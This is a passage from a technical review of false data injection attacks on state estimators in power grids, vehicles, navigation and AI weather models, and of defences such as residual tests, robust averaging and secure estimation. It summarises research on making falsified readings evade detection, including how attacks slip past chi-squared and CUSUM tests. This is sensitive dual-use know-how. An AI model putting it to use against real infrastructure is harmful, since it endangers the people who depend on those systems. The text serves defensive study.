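| With a = (1, 0, 0) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | (5.77, 3.23) | 0.23, −0.23, −0.23 |

In the last row the attacker controls only the first meter. The third meter now contradicts it, and the residuals more than double.

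An attacker who controls any two of these three meters can always find an undetectable injection. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, one exists whenever the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of state variables. Fewer meters are often enough, because each bus affects only nearby meters and most entries of H are zero. In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only ten meters to put a chosen error into one chosen variable. Only certain sets of ten work, and the attacker has to change all ten together.

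Liu and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The DC model is also inaccurate for large grids, where operators may use the nonlinear AC model instead. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) explains that an attacker who relies on the DC model is then more likely to trigger the test. To pass it, the attacker also needs the operator's current estimate of the state, which is hard to obtain.

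Learned estimators have the same problem. The false readings y + Hc are exactly what the meters would have produced, with the same noise, if the true state had been x + c. If the grid could plausibly be in state x + c, no method that uses only the present readings, whether derived from equations or trained on data, can distinguish the attack from the grid really being in that state.

### Learning the system instead of knowing it

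Researchers have begun to treat an outsider's knowledge of the measurement matrix H as a matter of degree. For instance, *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) grades attackers by the fraction of H's rows they have seen, from none to all. An attacker may also be able to work from past readings instead of H.

In the three-meter example, the genuine readings always satisfy y1 − y2 − y3 = 0, apart from noise. Anyone who watched the meters for long enough could discover this rule. The injection (1, 0, 1) escapes detection because it satisfies the rule too.

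Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that the same holds for any connected grid in the DC model when the meters measure line flows. Each closed loop of lines imposes one such rule. An attacker needs all these rules, and nothing else, to construct every undetectable injection. Their method recovers the rules from past readings alone. On a test grid with 118 buses, the recovered rules overlapped with the true ones by more than 99 per cent at noise levels up to about 6 per cent, and by about 91 per cent at 10 per cent noise.

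This result is serious, but the attacker must have recorded the flow on every line, which is a lot of access for an attack described as blind. For the AC model, the method also needs a map of the grid. Nobody has yet shown how to recover the full set of nonlinear rules from measurements alone.

Khojasteh and colleagues study a system that changes over time, and their attacker works in two phases. The system is

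x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u is the controller's command and g is a number that the controller knows and the attacker does not. For L steps the attacker only listens, and computes an estimate ĝ from the observed states and commands. The attacker then takes over, sending harmful commands to the machine and invented readings s to the controller:

s(t+1) = ĝ·s(t) + u(t) + w′(t)

where w′ is artificial noise of the right strength. When the controller subtracts what it expected, it is left with w′(t) + (ĝ − g)·s(t). If ĝ were perfect, this would look just like ordinary noise. Otherwise the error in ĝ adds a little extra variance, and the controller raises an alarm if the variance strays from its normal value by more than a tolerance δ.

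Over a long test, the attacker's chance of escaping detection is at least

1 − 2 / (1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where 1/β is the average squared size of the invented readings. With δβ = 0.1, the guaranteed chance is about 23 per cent after 20 steps of listening and 98 per cent after 100. In simulation, an attacker who had listened for eight steps did better than one who recorded 20 steps of genuine readings and played them back. The controller can slow the learning by adding a suitable random signal to its commands, although this makes the control less efficient.

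The attacker learns quickly partly because it sees the exact state and every command and knows the strength of the noise. It also has only one unknown number to estimate, whereas real systems have many.

Khazraei and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the false offsets for nonlinear systems. The training rewarded large errors in the estimate and penalised large residuals. They compared an attacker who could see the estimator's previous output during the attack with one who could see only the current sensor readings.

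In one test, a simulated car drove at 25 metres per second while the attacker falsified its sideways position and heading. After the longest training, both attackers pushed the car 10 metres from the lane centre in every trial. The better-informed attacker pushed it 14 metres in 99 per cent of trials, and the other did so in 82 per cent. Alarms were no more frequent than the 1 per cent expected without an attack. In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, attackers who falsified only the satellite position caused collisions on routes not used in training.

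Access to the estimator's output during the attack therefore made only a modest difference, and preparation mattered far more. Both attackers trained on a copy or model of the system and had access to its filter's predictions and gains. This is hard to arrange for a power station but easier for a mass-produced car, because an attacker can buy one.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Fang and colleagues assume a powerful attacker because, they argue, a system that can tolerate the worst attack can tolerate all the others. Anand and colleagues concede that attackers rarely have full knowledge, but keep the assumption as a benchmark. The history of the power grid supports this choice. The designers of the old tests prepared for several faulty meters at once, and even for correlated faults, but not for an attacker who knew the equations and could use a single line of algebra to defeat all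 the tests.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) argues that published attacks often assume detailed knowledge of the grid or access to its detector, and that an outsider rarely gains write access to every meter. Partial write access matters because the readings the attacker cannot change tend to contradict the altered ones, as the third meter did above.

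Exaggerating the threat also does harm, because a defence strict enough to stop a very capable attacker will discard some correct readings. With one of the settings that Fang and colleagues recommend against fully informed attackers, the error on unattacked data is 1.8 times what it would be with no defence. A car using that setting would have this larger error on every journey without an attack, which is the vast majority.

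A designer cannot simply assume the strongest attacker imaginable, because, as Anand and colleagues note, an attacker who knows the whole system and controls both its sensors and its commands is provably undetectable. Every useful model must therefore limit what the attacker knows or controls. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the training data or to at least one of the sensors. These are assumptions about the world, just as a limit of k sensors is.

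Assuming that an attacker knows a lot about a system is much easier to justify than assuming that they control many of its sensors. Keeping the system's equations secret gives little protection if an attacker can learn them by eavesdropping or by buying the same model of car. Controlling more sensors usually requires more equipment or a deeper intrusion, and a defender can make both harder. Anand and colleagues therefore use the minimum number of components that an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to how likely an attack is. By that measure, an attack on 10 of 1,122 meters is a greater concern than one on 40 of 50 sensors.

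## What corrupted readings have caused

Fang and colleagues call for more work on sensor attacks because the consequences could be "devastating". Recorded events partly support this. Spoofing disrupts flights and voyages on a large scale, and false readings have helped destroy machinery and contributed to deaths in at least one accident that involved no attacker. Evidence of harm through learned estimators comes mainly from simulations, in which researchers have made a leading AI weather model forecast storms that did not exist and put a real hurricane in the wrong place.

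### Aircraft and ships

Most recorded cases involve satellite navigation. A spoofed position spreads from the receiver to displays, autopilots and warning systems. Nothing in public accounts of these events suggests that any of the affected estimators used machine learning.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 193 per cent more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, and 67 per cent more reports of jamming. A year earlier its director general, Willie Walsh, had said that spoofing rose 500 per cent from 2023 to 2024, according to Nigerian NewsDirect (2025). If both figures measured the same thing, spoofing would have fallen by about half in 2025. A change in the data or the counting method seems at least as likely as a real fall.

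Totals for GPS interference are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 36,253 interference events recorded by the United Nations' aviation agency over 21 months, and a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) cites the airlines' association's rate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 31 in 2022. That rate covers lost signals, so it is weak evidence of how often aircraft received false positions.

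In aviation, corrupted readings have so far usually caused disruption. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 post from the US Government Accountability Office, describes attacks that delayed flights and put safety at risk at airports. IATA counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and its published summary does not link any of them to spoofing. Walsh credits redundant onboard systems with keeping flights safe.

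Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical-evacuation plane that hit a mountain in New Mexico at night, after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. The jamming blocked the plane's GPS readings rather than falsifying them.

At sea, much of the recent interference comes from the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. Jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. UKMTO, the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, lists 16 projectile strikes between 6 July and early August in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). Reports of interference were then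 below their March peak, and the office judged physical threats the greater concern in the area.

False positions also mislead people ashore. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and analysts estimate traffic from these messages. In November 2026 an Iranian tanker with no previous track appeared to sail past an American blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) calls the voyage unlikely and questions how well analysts can follow ships in the area. UKMTO bases its own counts of ships in the strait on AIS alone, so they miss any ship that has switched off its transmitter and could include one that does not exist.

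### Industrial plants

The best-known industrial case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let pressure build in the centrifuges. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010, although outsiders do not know how many Stuxnet broke.

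False commands caused the damage, and the replayed readings kept the operators from noticing in time to intervene. No learned estimator was involved, but one that took its input from the same sensors would also have received the replayed readings.

Recent attacks that falsify readings have been much cruder. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that activists had broken into internet-connected control equipment. They tampered with an automatic tank gauge at an oil and gas company, setting off false alarms. They also changed pressure values at a water plant, and the community's service deteriorated.

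Most other famous attacks on infrastructure did not depend on false readings. Ransomware led to the shutdown of the US Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and in 2024 hackers used equipment at American water plants to display political messages. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply, but later investigations found no evidence of an attack and blamed an operator's mistake.

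### A fatal sensor fault without an attacker

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor on the left side of the nose gave a reading about 21 degrees too high for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control software used only that sensor, although a second one on the right was working correctly. Because a high angle can mean an approaching stall, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. No attack was involved, and the software followed a fixed rule rather than a learned model.

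Indonesian investigators also found faults in the aircraft's design, its maintenance and the pilots' preparation. But the accident shows that a constant error in one reading can destroy an aircraft when the software acts on it without comparing it with another reading. In the measurement equation, the fault is a fixed offset a on one sensor, as in the simplest sensor attack. To cause it, an attacker would still have needed a way to reach that sensor.

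### A test at sea

In 2013 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS receivers of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. Their signals gradually replaced the real ones and made the yacht appear to drift sideways. The crew corrected for the apparent drift and steered the yacht off course, while the chart showed it back on course. The navigation equipment used no learned estimator and raised no alarm.

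In the test, the researchers had their transmitter on board, which gave them advantages an attacker would lack. The lidar attacks on real ground vehicles also took place under controlled conditions. These experiments show that the attacks are physically possible and that a crew or a control system will respond to the false estimate, but not how often an attacker could succeed against a stranger's vehicle.

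### A collision warning that comes too late

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) describes how false readings led to a crash in the CARLA driving simulator. A Kalman filter combines camera and radar readings to estimate the distance, velocity and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. A trained network finds that vehicle in the camera image, but the filter is not learned. The attacker knows the filter's parameters and changes the distance and velocity readings from the camera, but not those from the radar.

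If the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing at s metres per second, the system shows a red warning once the gap is no longer than

1.2s + s² / (0.8g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance that the gap shrinks while the driver reacts, which takes 1.2 seconds. The second is the distance that it shrinks during braking. In the main test, the car travels at 27 metres per second behind a vehicle doing 17, so s is 10 and the warning is due at about 25 metres. Each step of the simulation lasts a twentieth of a second.

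| | No attack | First ten red warnings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| First red warning | Step 98 | Step 108 |
| Driver starts braking | Step 122 | Step 132 |
| Gap at that moment | 14.57 m | 9.58 m |
| Gap needed for braking | 12.76 m | 12.76 m |
| Result | No collision | Collision |

Delaying the warning by half a second was enough to cause a collision. The attacker did this mainly by raising the camera's velocity reading, so that the filter estimated that the vehicle ahead was pulling away and the warning light turned green. Starting early helped because a Kalman filter carries its error forward. An attacker who started 1.25 seconds before the first warning was due suppressed all ten warnings, while one who started when it was due let one through. In a second scenario, the attacker created false red warnings, and the car braked for no reason with another vehicle 7 metres behind. This also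 caused a collision, assuming the driver behind did not react.

The attack required large changes to the sensor readings. Ma and colleagues found that the attacker had to be able to change readings by up to 18 metres per second to suppress all ten warnings. With a limit of 14, none of the ten lights turned green. A change of 18 could make a vehicle approaching at 10 metres per second appear in the camera readings to be receding at 8, while the radar readings remained correct. The simulated system never compared the two sensors.

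The simulated "driver" is a rule that brakes 1.2 seconds after the first red light, regardless of what is happening on the road, so the attack did not mislead a real person. The rule also brakes at only 0.4 g. A driver who began braking at 9.58 metres would just avoid the crash by braking at about 0.54 g, which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. The simulation does show that a wrong estimate lasting half a second can use up a warning system's whole safety margin if the driver depends on the warning.

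### Invented storms and a hidden hurricane

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google forecasting model that outperformed the best traditional medium-range system. Like other weather models, GenCast starts from a global grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and other values. Weather services build this grid by data assimilation, which blends readings from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations with the previous short-range forecast.

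GenCast uses the two latest grids to predict the next one, 12 hours ahead. It starts with random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two grids. To forecast further ahead, it repeats the process with its own output. Different starting noise produces a different forecast, so users run it several times and compare the results.

The attacker looks for a slight change to the two starting grids that will push the forecast towards a chosen result. In principle, the attacker can calculate how the forecast depends on each value, nudge the values to bring it closer to that result, and repeat. Calculating this through all 40 steps would take too much computing, so Imgrund and colleagues used a two-step approximation. In their tests, neither of two older one-step attacks on the same general type of model could produce extreme wind or rain within the permitted amount of noise.

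The researchers limited the added noise relative to the background error, which is the difference between the short-range forecast and the finished grid. The noise had to average zero for each variable, and its spread could be at most 0.25 per cent of the background error's standard deviation. About 100 satellites feed the main European forecasting system, so the average satellite accounts for more than 1 per cent of the total observation error. The researchers therefore regard their limit as a cautious estimate of what someone who controlled one satellite could do.

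The main experiment used 100 cities and towns chosen at random from the 1,000 largest population centres, each with a random date in 2022. The attacker altered the grids two days before the target time. A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from the normal value for that place and date by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of past yearly maxima.

| Forecast for the chosen place | Average noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at 0.25% noise | Chance of detection at the noise needed |
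|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | Below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

An increase of 30.7 metres per second, averaged over 12 hours, is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Attacks on places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise but still stayed within the limit. The results are averages, and Imgrund and colleagues do not report what proportion of the individual attacks succeeded.

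The attack is summarised as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but in the experiments this percentage describes the strength of the added noise, not the number of readings changed. One grid holds more than five million values, and the method lets the attacker change all of them slightly.

The researchers altered the grids two and a half days before the peak of each of three historical disasters to test whether an attacker could hide a real event. The false forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, showed no rain in the target region. The storm appeared to release its rain over the ocean and fade before landfall, which a forecaster might well believe. For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack removed the heat from the target area and its surroundings but overshot, producing a forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, unnaturally cold for a summer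 heat wave.

In the case of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attacker lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall near New Orleans and raised it at another point, which moved the forecast path to the false location. A city that relied on this forecast alone would have lost more than two days of preparation. The three cases were selected, so they do not show how often such attacks would succeed in hiding a disaster.

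### How much the weather attack assumes

The detection figures come from only one statistical test, which checks whether the grid contains more total noise than normal. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender exact knowledge of the normal amount, which no real service has. The same test detected the two older attacks more than 95 per cent of the time, except for one method's attacks on temperature (46 per cent). But it measures only the amount of noise, while the attacker's changes form a pattern chosen for its effect on GenCast. The result does not rule out detection by a test that looks for such patterns.

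The attacker also has full access to GenCast's parameters. This is realistic because developers have published many leading weather models. Without access, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error, and 1,000 trials would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

A much bigger assumption is that the attacker can edit the finished grid. Someone who controlled a satellite could alter only its raw data, before assimilation combined them with data from other sources. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their tight noise limit makes up for it, but the limit restricts only the size of the changes, not their precision. An attacker with one satellite would have to produce the right pattern across the grid indirectly, and would have to predict the grid to know what that pattern was. Services also issue new forecasts frequently, so the attacker would have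 to keep the forecasts wrong until people had acted on them. Future systems that learn to forecast directly from raw observations would make it easier for the attacker to produce the right pattern.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked the weather model FourCastNet with full knowledge of the model and direct access to its gridded input data. They tried to make a forecast for 24 hours ahead resemble the weather at 120 hours. This worked globally, even when they altered only the temperature near the ground. When they confined the changes to South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the target, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions. They did not test whether anyone could detect the changes.

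The study also describes its changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. Their overall size is 0.565 times that of the noise for the global temperature attack and 0.105 times for the regional one. But the noise covers all 20 weather variables over the whole globe, while each attack changes only one variable, and the regional attack changes it over about 6 per cent of the grid. Averaged over the values that the attacker changed, the changes are about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global attack and about twice as large in the regional one. The study therefore supports the finding that learned weather models are sensitive to deliberately chosen changes, but it is weaker evidence that the changes would escape notice.

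Weather services already use learned forecasts daily. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own learned model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a family of learned models in December 2025. Neither adopted GenCast or FourCastNet as its operational model, and both continued to run physics-based forecasts alongside the learned ones. If one forecast showed Katrina heading for New Orleans and another showed it heading elsewhere, a forecaster would at least have a reason to check both.

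Imgrund and colleagues consider comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones helpful but insufficient. A service that checks only forecasts of extreme weather will miss an attack that removes a storm from the forecast. A disagreement between the two forecasts also doesn't prove an attack, since learned models sometimes predict extreme events before physics-based ones do. Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics-based forecast from the altered grids, so the same changes might distort both forecasts. They recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasts unless services can fully trust their data.

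Attackers have broken into weather agencies before. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 attack on NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily interrupted satellite images. Interrupting data is very different from altering millions of values in a precise pattern without anyone noticing.

### How much of "devastating" is demonstrated

The Lion Air crash shows that a false reading can kill, and Stuxnet shows that attackers can use false readings to hide the destruction of machinery. Both involved conventional software rather than machine learning. None of the spoofing incidents described here is a confirmed case of mass death from a deliberately false reading, but there are so many incidents that such an accident has many chances to happen.

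Researchers have demonstrated large errors in learned estimators' weather forecasts and power-grid state estimates, but only in simulations. The claim that a wrong forecast could lead to a devastated city is an inference. It assumes that an attacker can shape the raw data, that the forecasting service does not notice, and that officials act on the false forecast alone. The attacker's control over the raw data is the least tested of these assumptions and matters most for judging how urgent the danger is.

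## Protecting estimators whose equations are known

Engineers defended state estimators against bad readings long before they began training estimators on data. The older defences check readings against the system's equations or against one another, and nearly all of these defences work only if most of the sensors are genuine.

### Testing the residual

The usual first defence is an alarm on the residual. In the earlier example filter, ordinary residuals have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The chi-squared test squares each residual, divides it by the normal variance (here 4) and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 9 corresponds to a residual of 6 metres. Noise alone produces one that large about once in 370 steps, so one reading a second would give a false alarm roughly every six minutes. Raising the limit to 8 metres reduces this to about one every four hours,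 but lets an attacker make bigger jumps unnoticed. Anand and colleagues describe the threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and the damage an attack can do.

Testing one residual at a time is a poor way to catch slow attacks. Against the earlier attack that keeps each residual about 1 metre too high, the 6-metre limit takes about 155 steps on average to produce an alarm, and by that time the estimate is nearly 40 metres out. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test does better because it keeps a running total S of the residuals r:

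S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + r(t) − b)

The allowance b stops ordinary noise from building up, and a second total tracks negative residuals in the same way. With b at 0.5 metres and an alarm threshold of 16 metres, false alarms are about as frequent as before, but the test detects the slow attack after about 29 steps, when the estimate is off by 7 metres.

An attacker who knows the test can adapt again. If every false reading is exactly 0.5 metres beyond the filter's prediction, the total stays at zero and the estimate still drifts 40 metres in 320 steps. One of the six tests that Anand and colleagues list would detect such constant residuals, because it compares the distribution of recent residuals with the usual one. Each extra test slows the attacker down but does not rule out an attack. On a power grid, the attacker may not have to go slowly, because some injections leave the residual unchanged.

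The operator also can't learn the true state from an alarm. Engineers traditionally identify the failed component by computing a separate residual for each possible fault. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that this requires too much computation when an attacker may have taken over any group of sensors.

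### Averages that resist a few false readings

When several sensors measure the same quantity, the estimator can combine their readings so as to limit the influence of extreme values. The table compares three methods for five sensors that measure a distance of about 10 metres. The trimmed mean here discards the highest and lowest readings and averages the other three.

| Readings (metres) | False readings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
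|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 50 | 1 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 50, 50 | 2 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 10.1 |
| 9.9, 10.0, 50, 50, 50 | 3 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 50 |

The trimmed mean withstands one false reading but not two, because it discards only one of them. The median withstands two, because it lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings as long as fewer than half of the readings are false, whatever values the attacker chooses. A third false reading gives the attacker a majority, and the median jumps from 10.1 to 50.

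A designer could trim two readings from each end instead of one, but would need to know in advance that two is enough. Trimming more than necessary throws away good data. The median, which is the most extreme trim, has a typical error about 25 per cent larger than the mean's when there are many sensors and the noise is Gaussian. Fang and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no averaging method of this kind can guarantee an accurate result when the number of attacked sensors is unknown.

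### Why the limit is half the sensors

A median is no help when the sensors measure different things, as the meters on a power grid do. Fawzi and colleagues found the general limit for linear systems without noise:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

The matrices A and C replace the functions f and h. The attacker controls at most q sensors, can make them report anything, and keeps the same ones throughout. A system is observable if its genuine readings over enough time steps determine its state. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can recover the true state despite any such attack if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

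To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that two states, P and Q, would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. Divide those sensors into two groups of q. If the system is in state P, an attacker can make the first group report what it would report in state Q. The first group's readings then fit Q, the second group's fit P, and the remaining sensors' readings fit both. The readings would be identical if the system were in state Q and the attacker had falsified the second group, so no algorithm can tell the two situations apart, however much computing power it has. If every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors, this attack fails, because two attacks on q sensors each cannot account for all the differences.

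Under this rule, the system with five distance sensors tolerates two false sensors, because removing any four (2q = 4) leaves one, which still gives the distance. It cannot tolerate three, because readings of 9.9, 10.0, 50, 50 and 50 could then mean a distance of 10 metres with three false sensors or 50 metres with two.

Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. In the earlier example of three power meters that read x1, x2 and x1 − x2, the readings 6.0, 3.0 and 2.3 are inconsistent, so the operator knows that at least one is wrong. But any two of the readings are consistent with some state, so the operator cannot tell which meter to ignore.

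An estimator with p sensors can tolerate q false ones only if q is less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost any randomly chosen matrices A and C reach this limit, but a power grid's matrices are not random. Their example, a standard grid with 14 buses and 35 sensors, has only one sensor for the rotor angle of a generator, and the system is unobservable without it. The theoretical maximum for 35 sensors is 17 false ones, but this grid tolerates none unless that sensor is protected.

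If a local controller has its own secure connection to the sensors, engineers can design its feedback so that a remote monitoring centre tolerates as many false sensors as possible, with almost no loss of freedom in how they make the system behave. Aiming only to stabilise the system, without estimating its state, does not avoid the limit on false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any controller that can steer the system to rest quickly enough despite q false sensors must receive enough information to recover the state.

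The proofs depend on the attacker keeping the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation, and an attacker has little reason to give one up. Fang and colleagues drop this assumption. If an attacker falsifies 10 of 50 sensors at each step, and picks 10 new ones each time, 30 sensors have given false readings after three steps. A method that accepts or rejects each sensor for the whole period would have to reject all 30, but it can correct at most 24.

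### Searching for the attacked sensors

Even when the state can be recovered, the computation may take too long. The obvious method is to leave out each possible group of q sensors in turn and check whether the remaining readings agree. For 50 sensors with ten attacked, there are 10,272,278,170 groups. At a thousand groups a second, the search could take 119 days, but a car needs the estimate within a second. Checking beforehand by brute force that the system satisfies the 2q condition would take even longer, since there are about 47 trillion ways to remove 20 sensors from 50.

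Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, use a version of this search that runs continuously. With N sensors and at most N_A attacked, they build one estimator for every group of N − N_A sensors and another for every group of N − 2N_A. The system compares each large group's estimate with those of all the smaller groups inside it, and adopts the estimate of the large group with the smallest disagreement. The five distance sensors form ten groups of three and five groups of one. The group reading 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres averages 10.0, which is within 0.1 of each member, while every other group of three contains a disagreement of more than 20 metres.

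Gootzen and Chong designed their method for low-voltage electricity networks, where customers' voltage readings arrive at irregular intervals. It handles a limited form of nonlinearity and worked in simulation. Fifteen estimators are easy to run, but the same design would need 47 trillion estimators for a system of 50 sensors with ten attacked.

Researchers have found two main ways round the search. Fawzi and colleagues replace the number of sensors that disagree with a state by the total size of the disagreements, and look for the state that makes this total smallest:

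minimise |y1 − x| + |y2 − x| + … + |yp − x|

This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it quickly without trying every group. When all the sensors measure the same quantity, the answer is the median of their readings. For other systems, the shortcut works only if the difference between any two states appears on enough sensors, as the 2q condition requires, and is also spread fairly evenly among them.

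In tests on the 14-bus grid with the rotor-angle sensor protected, the method always recovered the state when up to four sensors were attacked, and did so more than 90 per cent of the time with up to 12. In a random system with 20 sensors, it was fully reliable only with up to five attacked sensors, although the theoretical limit was nine. The researchers chose the attacked sensors at random in both tests, so an attacker who selected the most damaging ones might succeed with fewer.

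*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) keeps the search exact but avoids checking most sets of sensors. In its solver, Imhotep-SMT, a logic solver proposes a set of attacked sensors, and a numerical solver checks whether some state fits the readings of all the others to within the noise. If none does, the numerical solver identifies a few sensors that cannot all be genuine, and the logic solver rules out every proposal that treats them all as genuine. In the five-sensor example, the readings 9.9 and 50 cannot both be right, so a single check eliminates every proposal that treats both as genuine.

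Imhotep-SMT took about a tenth as long as the alternatives in simulations, and it is guaranteed to find a correct answer, within a tolerance, when the 2q condition holds. The convex shortcut has no such guarantee, and Shoukry and colleagues found cases where it gave the wrong state. A later paper, *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015), extends the solver to some nonlinear systems and demonstrates it on a simulated quadrotor drone.

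Checking the 2q condition has also become much faster for many systems. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that it is enough to examine the system's modes, the basic patterns that combine to form any motion of a linear system. The method counts the sensors on which each mode is visible, and the smallest count must exceed 2q. This took 183 seconds for a simulated mobile-phone network with 503 measurement channels, where brute force would have needed about 10¹⁴⁹ tests. The speedup disappears in systems where many modes grow or decay at exactly the same rate.

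Most of these methods work on a stored window of readings. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (October 2026), describes the theory for that case as well established. Estimators that use only the latest reading are less mature, even for attacks that add a constant offset. For one promising family, researchers have proved convergence only for systems whose behaviour is periodic. A full analysis with noise is missing, and extending these methods to nonlinear systems is an open problem.

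Knowing that an offset is constant does not remove the need to assume that only a few sensors are attacked. If a parked car's only position sensor has a constant error of 40 metres, its readings are the same as those for a car parked 40 metres further on. Ballotta and colleagues explain that the same ambiguity arises in any system with a quantity that stays fixed from step to step, including models of power networks.

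### Byzantine inference and trust scores

A similar problem in distributed computing is the Byzantine generals problem, in which several parties must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, although some are traitors who may send anything. Byzantine inference applies this idea to sensors, and the usual assumption is again that more than half are honest. Fang and colleagues object that such methods can do very badly when this assumption is false. Distributed machine learning has the same problem, because some computers may submit false updates to the shared model, and it uses the same remedies, including medians and trimmed means.

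A system can tolerate false readings from a majority of its sensors if it has other evidence about which ones are reliable. Trust scores provide this evidence by estimating how likely each source is to be false, perhaps based on its past behavior. If the sensors reading 9.9 and 10.0 have earned much more trust than the three reading 50, the estimator can use the minority's readings. Fang and colleagues rule this out for their problem because their attack model gives the defender no such evidence. A good record is also weak evidence that a source is reliable, since an attacker can leave its readings accurate until it has earned trust.

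A system's physical design can give firmer grounds for trusting some measurements. In Al-Eryani's phone network, some measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can own, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot forge. The model has six cells in a ring and six handset channels. With two trusted counters, the estimator tolerates one false channel. With three, it tolerates two false channels if it treats all nine channels alike, and six if it knows which ones to trust.

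Six of nine is well over half, but this doesn't contradict Fawzi and colleagues, whose limit applies when any sensor might be false. The improvement is sudden because three trusted counters are enough to determine the state, so the estimator can ignore the handsets. A designer may gain more from adding one sensor that an attacker cannot reach than from adding many ordinary ones.

### Recorded data instead of equations

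For linear systems, *Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) uses a recording of the system in normal operation instead of its equations. Fang and colleagues reject many of the older defences for use with learned estimators because those defences require a known mathematical model, so their objection is only partly right for linear systems.

Their method relies on a property of linear systems. If a recording is varied enough and is cut into overlapping windows of equal length, every sequence of that length that the system could produce is a weighted sum of those windows. For example, if a tank loses half its water every minute and the recording is 8, 4, 2, 1, the windows are (8, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 1), and any genuine sequence of three readings must be a multiple of (4, 2, 1). The readings (12, 6, 9) are not. The first two fit the multiple (12, 6, 3), and no other pair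 fits any multiple, so if only one reading is false, it must be the 9.

For larger systems, the method looks for a weighted sum of recordings that matches the received data on all but k channels. It is guaranteed to find the right answer only if, after any 2k channels are removed, the data from the remaining channels still determine the whole sequence. The same requirement applies when the equations are known, so learning the system from data does not increase the number of false sensors the method can tolerate.

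Yan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chain of three weights joined by springs, using a recording only 11 steps long. An exhaustive search took 156 milliseconds, and the convex shortcut took 15. With 30 weights, the shortcut took 14 milliseconds on average. It also recovered the outputs despite noise, though less accurately when a whole channel was false than when single readings were.

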